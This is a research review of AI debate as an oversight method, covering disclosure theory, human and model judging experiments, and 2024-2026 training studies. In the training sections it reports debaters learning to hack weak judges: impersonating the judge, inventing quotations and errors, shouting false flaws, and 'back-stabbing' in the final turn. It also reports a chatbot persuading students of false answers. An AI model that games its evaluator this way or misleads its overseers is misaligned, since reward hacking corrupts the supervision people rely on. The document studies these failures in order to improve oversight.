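People seem to reason this way to some extent. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent had just shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and they could reply with an improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, although its location had no bearing on the question. In a version about television schedules, 69% of 58 students thought it better to counter Tuesday's report with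 Wednesday's than with Thursday's. Skipping Wednesday sounds like conceding that its report wouldn't help.

Two changes to the rules would remove all the mistakes. In one, the first debater names three points without proving any of them, and the second wins only by showing that one is false, which takes a single piece of evidence. Irving and colleagues used the same idea in an informal game about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel but could say anything about the others. If Alice called a pixel green and Bob knew she was lying, he could reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden meant accepting her claim.

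The other change lets debaters concede points. Suppose the first debater has points 1, 3 and 4, and concedes point 2. Under Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, the second debater must show one of points 1, 3 and 4, and can't. The judge reaches the right decision because the rule gives the first debater a reason to disclose an unfavorable fact.

These results depend on the judge knowing in advance which five points matter. A judge reading free-form arguments about a new subject has no numbered list and can't easily tell which reply is missing. Glazer and Rubinstein say they were not offering a general theory of debate, and they doubt that people would use rules as intricate as their best one, since real rules have to be easy to state in ordinary language.

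### The digit experiment of 2018

The handwritten-digit game was the first experiment on AI debate, and it is close to a feature debate, with pixels as the features and an image classifier as the judge. Irving and colleagues compared debate with showing the classifier the same number of pixels chosen at random:

| Pixels shown | Correct with random pixels | Honest side wins, if the liar can change digits | Honest side wins, if the liar commits first |
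|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the classifier during the search. In the version with commitment, Irving and colleagues played out all nine possible lies on each image, one for each wrong digit, and counted a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. Because the search was partly random, this gave the liar extra chances to win by luck. To reduce this effect, they averaged each lie over three games.

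Making the liar name a digit before the first pixel accounted for more than two thirds of the accuracy gain over random pixels in four-pixel games and about half in six-pixel games. Without that commitment, the liar won if the classifier preferred any wrong digit, so the honest side had to rule out nine alternatives with two or three pixels. The commitment let the honest side aim its pixels at a single lie. It also reduced the advantage of moving second. In four-pixel games without the commitment, the honest side won 51.0% of the time when moving first and 68.4% when moving second, compared with 83.8% and 86.7% when the liar had to commit. This fits Kovařík and Carey's warning sign, since the version in which order mattered more was also less accurate.

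The judge in Irving and colleagues' experiment was a classifier they had trained on random pixels, so it never learned that a debater might have a motive for showing one pixel and not another. They decided against training it together with the debaters because that would have required knowing the right answers during the game, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Anyone who wanted to train a judge to be properly suspicious would face the same difficulty.

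### When checking facts makes the judge worse

The theorems assume that the judge can rely on the facts debaters state, but in practice a judge may be able to check only a few. In 2026 a researcher tested this with debates about three fictional continents, each described in about a page. The debaters, two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, could read the descriptions, but the judge could not. The judge could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a statement from the debate. There were three debates on each of 106 questions, or 318 in total. The table shows how often the side defending the wrong answer won.

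| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

With two checks, the number of debates the larger judge got wrong rose from 6 to 30. The last figure in its row suggests that the harm disappears when the judge can check nearly everything, but that figure comes from only 39 debates.

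The researcher read the debates in which checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from checking a statement by the honest debater and getting a misleading answer. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but no dispute, yet the checking model answered no, which made the honest debater look unreliable. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge instead checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater more.

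This was a small test with models that were no longer among the best, and a better checker would have prevented some of the errors. The smaller judge's errors are more worrying for training, because a debater who learned that the judge rewards confirmed statements could fill its turns with true but useless ones. Elasky and colleagues found that checking could also make debate work. On code and logic problems, debate beat consultancy when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. Both conditions held in three of the five model pairings. In the other two, judges checked much less once a critic joined, and debate didn't help.

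Better checking could also do harm even if the judge makes no mistakes. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, by the economist Kartik and co-authors, finds that when informants must give something up to disclose verifiable facts, a decision-maker can be worse off with more informants or better outside information. Under some conditions, each informant discloses less because others may supply the information anyway. In a short debate, every disclosure uses up a turn. The test with fictional continents could not have detected this effect, because the debates were already complete when the checks began.

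### Facts that winning gives no reason to disclose

A fact that hurts a debater's case will stay hidden if only that debater knows it. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a 1994 model by Shin in which two parties each receive some of the evidence about how much one owes the other. They can withhold evidence but can't fabricate it. In equilibrium, each reports only the evidence that helps its own case. The judge can't infer much from silence, since the silent party may not know the fact either. Two copies of one model that have read the same documents will mostly know the same things, so fewer facts can stay hidden this way. The risk is greater when one of them did the work under discussion, because it may know about a shortcut that left no trace in the result.

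Debaters also have no reason to raise a fact that hurts both answers equally. Suppose a company is choosing between two programs with the same security flaw, and Alice argues for one while Bob argues for the other. Alice gains nothing by pointing out the flaw in Bob's program, because Bob will reply that hers has it too. The flaw has zero weight as evidence about which program is better, and in a feature debate it counts as irrelevant. But the company might have bought neither program if it had known about the flaw. A debater could win by answering "neither", but only if debaters choose their own answers instead of being assigned them.

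Debaters leave out other facts because there is no room for them, even though both debaters know them and one would like the judge to hear them. In the one-fact car debate, for example, Bob has no room for his second and third defects. Being suspicious doesn't help the buyer much, because the debate would sound the same if rust were the car's only defect. Bob needs a rule like Glazer and Rubinstein's, under which he could claim all three defects at once and Alice would have to find a false one.

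## Judging by persuasiveness: does the more convincing side tend to be right?

Rewarding debaters for winning makes sense only if the winner is usually right. The argument that it will be has three premises:

- Debaters try to win.
- A true answer is easier to defend than a false one.
- When a debater says something false, the opponent exposes it and the judge notices.

If all three hold, the debater with the true answer should usually be more convincing. More skillful debaters should also make the judge more accurate, because the honest side has better material. Developers could then reward persuasiveness, which they can measure without knowing the answers, and get more accurate verdicts.

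When two copies of one model defend opposite answers, the judge's accuracy is the win rate of the copy with the correct answer. Accuracy above 50% means that defending the correct answer was an advantage, unless the judge could have guessed the answer without the debate. Most tests of this have used debaters that were not trained on the judge's verdicts, and trained debaters may behave differently.

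### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Michael and colleagues gave debaters a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters and a difficult question about it that had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. The judge saw only the question and the answers. Since the stories were fiction, general knowledge didn't help, and in 91% of the debates the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team, and leaderboards gave them a reason to win. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that software had matched to the story.

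Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and they needed fewer rounds (an average of 2.7, compared with 4.0). Consultants who had to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 often repeated itself (35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people), and it was bad at misleading judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

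A few months later, Khan and colleagues got debate to work with AI debaters, using the same collection of stories. For their main comparison, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and kept the most persuasive one. Each debate lasted three rounds.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
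| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

A GPT-4-Turbo judge that could read the whole story was 92.5% accurate, so debate closed well over half of the gap between a judge with no access to the story and one with full access. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are useful mainly for the pattern they show.

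### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

To find out whether better debaters help the truth, Khan and colleagues needed a measure of skill that didn't depend on the correct answers. They held a tournament among 20 debaters, which they built from four language models by varying how many drafts each model wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. From the win rates they calculated Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

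1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A debater is expected to win 50% of debates against an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 76% with a lead of 200. Like the plain win rate, the rating depends only on the judge's choices.

Khan and colleagues then used the correct answers to give each debater two separate ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. Debaters were generally more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and the difference was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers also had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge was right. Both sides of such a debate are equally skilled, so the side with the correct answer must have gained more from the extra skill.

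Consultants showed the opposite pattern. When Khan and colleagues selected consultants' most persuasive drafts, consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones, and judges became less accurate. A developer who rewards a single AI for being convincing could therefore make its false answers harder to detect.

Debaters can also get high ratings for reasons unrelated to the truth. GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments as a judge, and debaters' ratings rose when they were allowed more words. Khan and colleagues therefore set strict word limits.

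### Where the truth's advantage came from

Much of the advantage came from the quotations. Khan and colleagues compared debates in which the debaters could only quote the story, could only argue in their own words, or could do both. Judges did worst with only arguments, because without verified evidence, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent another story in which that answer was correct. They did best with only quotations, so letting debaters explain the quotations helped the wrong side. Khan and colleagues still allowed both in their main experiments, since people find such debates more natural to read.

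Some of the advantage may also have come from debaters' reluctance to lie. Models assigned a wrong answer often conceded, so the researchers revised their prompts and chose plausible wrong answers to make this rarer. Companies train these models to be honest, so they may argue badly for anything they don't believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended their own beliefs, though arguing against those beliefs could produce more elaborate and better-made arguments. People usually take the advantage as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it would also appear if models argued best for what they believed, whether or not it was true.

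The truth seems to have little advantage when there is no opponent or verified evidence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates discussed questions about physics, probability and logic with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. In the final conversation of the first experiment, it always argued against the student's original answer. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across four experiments, true answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answers.

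Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, and for that final conversation they used one of the questions each student was least sure about. The average conversation lasted just over a minute. People with more knowledge or more time might have resisted the false answers better. But people who ask an AI for advice often know little about the subject and decide quickly.

A judge who hears from both sides depends less on one speaker's honesty. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two AI judges assessed claims about Covid and the climate. Both became more accurate when a single consultant defended the right answer and much less accurate when the consultant defended the wrong one. Their accuracy varied less when they heard two debaters.

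### When opponents miss the lie

An opponent helps only if it finds the falsehood and the judge pays attention. Michael and colleagues went through every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each, and noted what had gone wrong. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge hadn't managed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate the honest side can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the failed debates it didn't use important evidence when it should have. In 38%, it made a clear argument that the judge overlooked, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before anyone could reply. (A single debate could have several of these problems.)

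Michael and colleagues expect stronger debaters to leave out less of the evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of wrong verdicts by human judges was a weak case from the honest side, usually because of badly chosen quotations. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and neither study could show what the best possible liar would do.

When Khan and colleagues extended debates to as many as six rounds, their strongest AI judge became no more accurate, and a weaker one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, got worse after the second round. These results are consistent with the theorems about debates that are too short, because those theorems assume a judge who makes good use of every fact. A weak judge may instead be confused by the extra text.

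### When nothing is hidden from the judge

In the story debates, even a mediocre debater could help by quoting a passage the judge had never seen. If future AI systems are better than their supervisors at reasoning, and not just better informed, debate will have to do more than show judges text they haven't read.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. The other six covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, including one set with images, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying strength judged. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but a judge who answers alone is harder to beat.

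When the article was hidden, debate beat answering alone for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Letting the judge read the article worked better still. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

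Kenton and colleagues also found a weaker link between persuasiveness and accuracy. All five debaters they rated were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, but this advantage wasn't clearly larger for more skilled debaters. More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts when the judge couldn't see the article, but made little difference otherwise. Picking the most persuasive of four drafts seemed to raise a debater's rating without making the judge significantly more accurate. Khan and colleagues' finding that persuasive debaters help the judge may therefore have depended on the judge needing the debaters' quotations.

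Kenton and colleagues used only AI judges, and human judges may benefit more from such debates. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, which also hid no text from the judges, people judging claims about unfamiliar technologies were correct 41% of the time before a debate and 58% after it. Consultancy did not significantly change their accuracy.

### Critics on code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues have since examined more closely why debate helps some judges and not others. In their debates, one model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons, and both then make further speeches. A weaker model from the same developer judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic present. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an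 answer it believes is wrong, which makes consultancy a stronger competitor to debate than in the earlier studies.

It also makes the debate less adversarial. A researcher who had worked on zero-sum debate said the set-up sounded more like a grader with extra support. The experiment is a good test of whether a second opinion exposes mistakes, but it doesn't test how debaters behave when one can win only if the other loses.

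The models worked on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Hidden tests checked whether each program was correct. In the puzzles, the solver has to work out a rule from a few colored grids and apply it to a new one. The judge saw the same problem as the debaters.

Plain accuracy can make a careless judge look good. If 60.8% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts all of them is 60.8% accurate without catching a single mistake. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1. It starts with a score for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

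F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For the verdict "correct", hits are correct solutions that the judge accepts, false alarms are wrong solutions that it accepts, and misses are correct solutions that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect", and a perfect judge gets 1. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

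The table gives results for the five pairs of models. The last two columns show how often correct verdicts involved some checking by the judge itself, such as tracing the program on an example.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
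| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped only the first three judges, although the experiment could have missed gains smaller than about 0.03 to 0.05 for the other two. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, wrongly accepted solutions fell from 18.3% of all cases to 8.3%. In training, each of those mistakes would have rewarded the proposer for a wrong solution.

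#### A critic who knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues compared how well the critic and the judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones when the judge saw only the solution. The critic was better in the three pairs where debate helped. In the other two, they were about equal, so the judge had little to learn from the critic. In all five pairs, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

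Another test on the Qwen programming debates supports this explanation. The researchers kept the transcripts but replaced the judge with the larger model that had played the critic. The score after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score after debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Most of debate's advantage disappeared because the new judge could find the mistakes without help.

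The judge's instructions mattered too. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense, which made the smaller Qwen judge reject correct solutions when there was no critic to confirm them. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.07. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable for this pair.

#### Checking the criticism or taking it as testimony

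The other condition is that the judge treats criticism as a claim to check. One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that no tree of that size can have. Without the critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out that the minimum total was higher than the program assumed, the judge constructed a three-node case, worked through it and found the error.

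The gpt-oss judge had a similar chance and missed it. The critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was 0. The judge replied with a table listing a special rule for 0 that the program did not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The figures for checking come from Claude Opus's labels of the transcripts, and no person verified a sample of those labels. The gpt-oss judge's fall from 82% to 31% is too large to dismiss as labeling error, but small differences in those columns mean little.

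Other evidence suggests that even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. A post about the same project, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly. For the stronger Qwen pair, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because solutions that fool a good critic are probably harder to judge. But Elasky and colleagues think that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's better judgment, with the judge often just approving what the critic says.

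In each of the five pairs, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both missing, so the main comparison can't show which matters more. Replacing the judge gives separate evidence that the critic's advantage matters, but the researchers didn't run an equivalent test that changed only how much a judge checked.

Critics also raised false objections, rejecting correct solutions in less than 2% of cases on the puzzles and in 3% to 11% on the programming problems. A made-up rule for a puzzle is easy to test against the examples, but a made-up account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that doesn't run the program.

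#### One critique was enough

The judges did about as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs where debate helped, adding the later speeches left at least 94% of the verdicts unchanged. The benefit came from an independent check, and the rebuttals added almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the study didn't cover.

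The post added competition mathematics, and debate then beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject. But some of those gains reflect the weakness of consultancy more than the strength of debate. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate. Hearing the proposer defend its work lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic only brought it back to about where it had been.

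Commenters also questioned the use of macro-F1, which gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly balanced, as they tend to be after a debate. Elasky and colleagues calculated what judges would have scored by guessing at random while accepting the same share of solutions. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, the change in balance accounted for about 0.01 of the 0.14 gain. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points.

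### Where the premises hold

True answers were easier to defend when the judge could trust the evidence, such as verified quotations, or test a claim directly, such as by checking it against a puzzle's examples. When people had only a fluent argument to judge by, a false answer could be just as easy to defend.

Opponents exposed falsehoods when they knew something that the judge didn't. In the story debates they had the text, and in the programming and puzzle debates they were better than the judge at spotting mistakes. This is encouraging for supervising systems more capable than people, since a critic as capable as the system should know much more than the judge. But a judge who relies on the critic's greater knowledge will also find it hard to tell when the critic is wrong.

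The premise that experiments with AI systems have tested least well is that debaters try to win. Some of the models conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree with the proposer. Selecting persuasive drafts adds some pressure to win, but the drafts contain only arguments that the model already tends to write. Training can teach a debater new arguments, including false ones that persuade a particular judge.

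## Training debaters to win: what they learn to argue

Researchers who trained debaters to win have asked whether the judge's verdicts or the debaters' answers became more accurate, and how the arguments changed. Sometimes the answers improved while the arguments got worse.

### How a verdict changes a model

One verdict is a poor guide to an argument's quality, because the judge might have sided with that debater anyway. Researchers therefore have the model write several arguments from the same position and let the judge decide each resulting debate. They then adjust the model to make the higher-scoring arguments more likely.

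Arnesen, Rein and Michael did this with pairs of speeches in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Suppose Alice writes two versions of an opening speech, and then two versions of a second speech to follow each opening. This makes four debates. With the first opening, the judge ends up 80% and 60% confident in Alice's answer, and with the second, 60% and 40%. The openings therefore score 0.7 and 0.5. The researchers converted the difference into a target:

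P(first opening is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.7 − 0.5))) = 80%

They then trained the model to prefer the first opening to that degree. The 7 sets how much a difference in confidence counts, and they picked it after a few trials. They also tried rewarding the logarithm of the judge's confidence, as Michael and colleagues had done with human debaters. The resulting model won only 41% of its debates against the one rewarded for confidence itself.

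Both versions of a speech defend the same assigned answer, so this kind of training can teach a debater how to argue for an answer but not which answer to choose.

Google DeepMind's 2026 study of mathematics problems used a method that can teach both. For each problem, the program picks one turn of the debate at random and keeps everything before it fixed. The model writes several versions of that turn, and each leads to its own verdict. If the turn is Alice's solution, the versions may contain different answers, so Alice can get a higher reward by solving the problem correctly.

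### More quotations in 2024

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate the kind of story questions used in the earlier studies, with a judge that couldn't see the story. Researchers at Anthropic had tried training debaters on such questions in 2023, but this did not clearly make judges more accurate.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained to imitate human judges. Before that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time. Such a judge would have made consultancy too easy for debate to beat.

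Training made debaters more persuasive. The starting model won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself, and the final one won 67%. Judges were also 4 percentage points more accurate with the final debaters, even though the training never used the correct answers. Consultants also became more persuasive, and their success rate rose from 36% to 50%, but judges became no more accurate.

The two kinds of training also led to different arguments. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this figure varied so much that the drop was barely significant. In the consultants' second speech, 98% of what they quoted had already appeared in the first. A consultant can still persuade the judge this way because no opponent presents better evidence.

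The researchers then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to persuade the original judge in particular.

Debaters did not seem to learn to rebut each other usefully. In one debate about why a family was traveling through space, each debater opened the second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. One of them then quoted a grandfather's complaint about an unreliable vehicle as proof that the family was traveling for money. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, where nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates. They were almost as accurate (75% compared with 77%) when they read a case for each side by consultants who hadn't seen each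 other's arguments. The judges' accuracy probably came mostly from the extra quotations, which fits Khan and colleagues' finding that verified quotations were the main reason the truth had an advantage.

### DeepMind's experiment with mathematics

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported results from a harder setting, in which the judge sees the whole problem and Alice must produce an answer instead of defending an assigned one. One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice and Bob. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those in a competition for strong high school students. Alice was slightly worse than the judge at solving them at first but soon overtook it.

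They compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge read Alice's solution without any criticism. In the other, a program checked Alice's answer against the correct one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

#### Reward and accuracy

Judge hacking shows up as a rising reward without a matching improvement in the work. To detect it, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

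MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

Suppose Alice solves 73 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 70 of the correct solutions and 9 of the wrong ones. Alice's average reward is 0.79 and the MCC is 0.68. After more training, Alice still solves 73, but the wrong solutions have become more convincing. The judge now accepts 72 correct solutions and 22 wrong ones, so the average reward rises to 0.94 while the MCC falls to 0.32.

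Something similar happened when Alice trained on the judge alone, except that Alice's accuracy also fell after an early peak. With debate, the reward rose less, the MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training. The table shows results on problems the model hadn't trained on.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
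| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Stays about level |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Stays about level |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on known answers (2.1 points out of 4.7). That percentage is less certain than it looks, because it rests on a difference of two points and the result for training on known answers comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues also warn that their statistics overstate confidence, because they treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

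The shape of the curves matters more, because developers without correct answers to check against can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training on the judge alone. With debate, training too long would matter less.

#### What Alice learned without an opponent

When Alice trained on the judge alone, its solutions began to include remarks written as if by the judge or by Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of solutions included such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Alice also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

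In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary always types the top letter. The task was to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given that letter 8 has been typed by lunch. Alice answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. Alice also added an imaginary Bob who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic, and she predicted an "Easy win". The real judge accepted her solution.

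Tricks like these work on almost any problem, which may be why models pick them up readily. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems. This hurt performance on new problems much more when Alice was trained on known answers than when Alice was trained to convince the judge. They concluded that skill at convincing a judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does.

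#### What Bob learned

With Bob present, Alice stopped impersonating the judge but still took shortcuts. Bob developed two main lines of attack. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims that she hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. He also quibbled over the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers were supposed to be real or complex. Quibbling sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

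Some of Bob's criticism was very good. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She found a lower bound for one of the quantities, assumed the quantity could reach it, and got about 15.86. Bob replied in fewer than 100 words that the bound was unattainable, so the expression could not equal Alice's minimum. The judge checked this and ruled against Alice. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the mistake Bob found had changed the answer by less than 1%.

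In another debate, Alice gave a complete and correct solution, but Bob falsely claimed there was a "single, outcome-changing error" in how she had treated a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. Bob used much the same confident wording in both debates, so a judge couldn't have told them apart by tone.

In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues described how Bob used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject Alice's solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They call this judge hacking. Bob became more aggressive when allowed 150 words instead of 100.

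Bob behaved worst when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to 50 words. Bob regularly invented quotations from Alice or falsely claimed that she had misread the question, instead of criticizing the mathematics. When Alice could reply, she also turned to capital letters and accusations, but allowing the reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy nearly to its level with the normal judge. Replies did not help with the normal judge, because its verdicts were already reliable without them.

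#### Rewards correct only the behavior that loses

Kenton and colleagues also instructed one debater, Alice, to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Early in training Alice did this, sometimes so clumsily that the visible solution contained the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But wrong answers lost too often, and Alice gradually went back to solving the problems correctly.

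They also instructed Bob to argue for the wrong verdict every time. With the weakened judge, Bob invented arithmetic errors and other flaws. Training on verdicts stopped a debater from following an instruction that made it lose, but it did not stop these inventions, because the judge believed them and they helped Bob win. Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

Bob relied on tricks even though it could learn to spot mistakes. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, based on the correct answers, and Bob learned to do this reasonably well. Bob learned slowly when they instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

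### Limits on the critic

Those results all depended on limiting the length of Bob's arguments. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's criticism kept getting longer because the judge favored long arguments. Bob came to win almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. In the main experiments, Bob could reason privately at any length but lost reward for showing the judge more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

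The researchers accept that the critic, Bob, may lie because they keep only Alice's first answer. In their view, an aggressive Bob makes training cautious, since Alice gets a high reward only if her solution is convincing enough to withstand his criticism.

Training can still reward Alice for being correct when Bob misleads the judge. Suppose the judge, left alone, would accept 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, and Bob's exaggerations lower these figures to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but being correct still raises Alice's expected reward by 0.3, as it did before. That incentive would shrink if Bob's tricks reduced acceptance of correct solutions more than acceptance of wrong ones. If Bob persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, Alice gains almost nothing by being correct. This may be why accuracy collapsed without the word limit, although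 Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the training works.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a word limit has its own drawback, because some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain. If Bob can't explain them, the judge will miss them, and Alice will be rewarded for subtle errors. Results were similar with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, so the limit doesn't seem to have done much harm on these problems. But competition problems have short answers, and a critic can often refute one by naming a single bad step. A flaw in a long research project could take pages to explain, and it would then be harder to choose between a critic who shouts and one who can't finish explaining.

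### Better answers from a judge who was increasingly wrong

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and published a progress update. Their debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, and the judge was usually the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. One debater proposed a solution to a mathematics problem and the other criticized it. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke last.

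The proposer's answers became more accurate during training. With the weak judge, debate did better than training the proposer on the judge alone and worse than training on known answers, as the researchers had expected. With a stronger judge, the methods' results were too close to tell apart.

Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got much worse. After about 50 training steps in the longer version, the weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, calling it incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof". It had also learned to agree with the proposer in its first turn and then attack in its last, when nobody could reply. The researchers called this a "back-stab". The same approach also misled the stronger judge, but more slowly.

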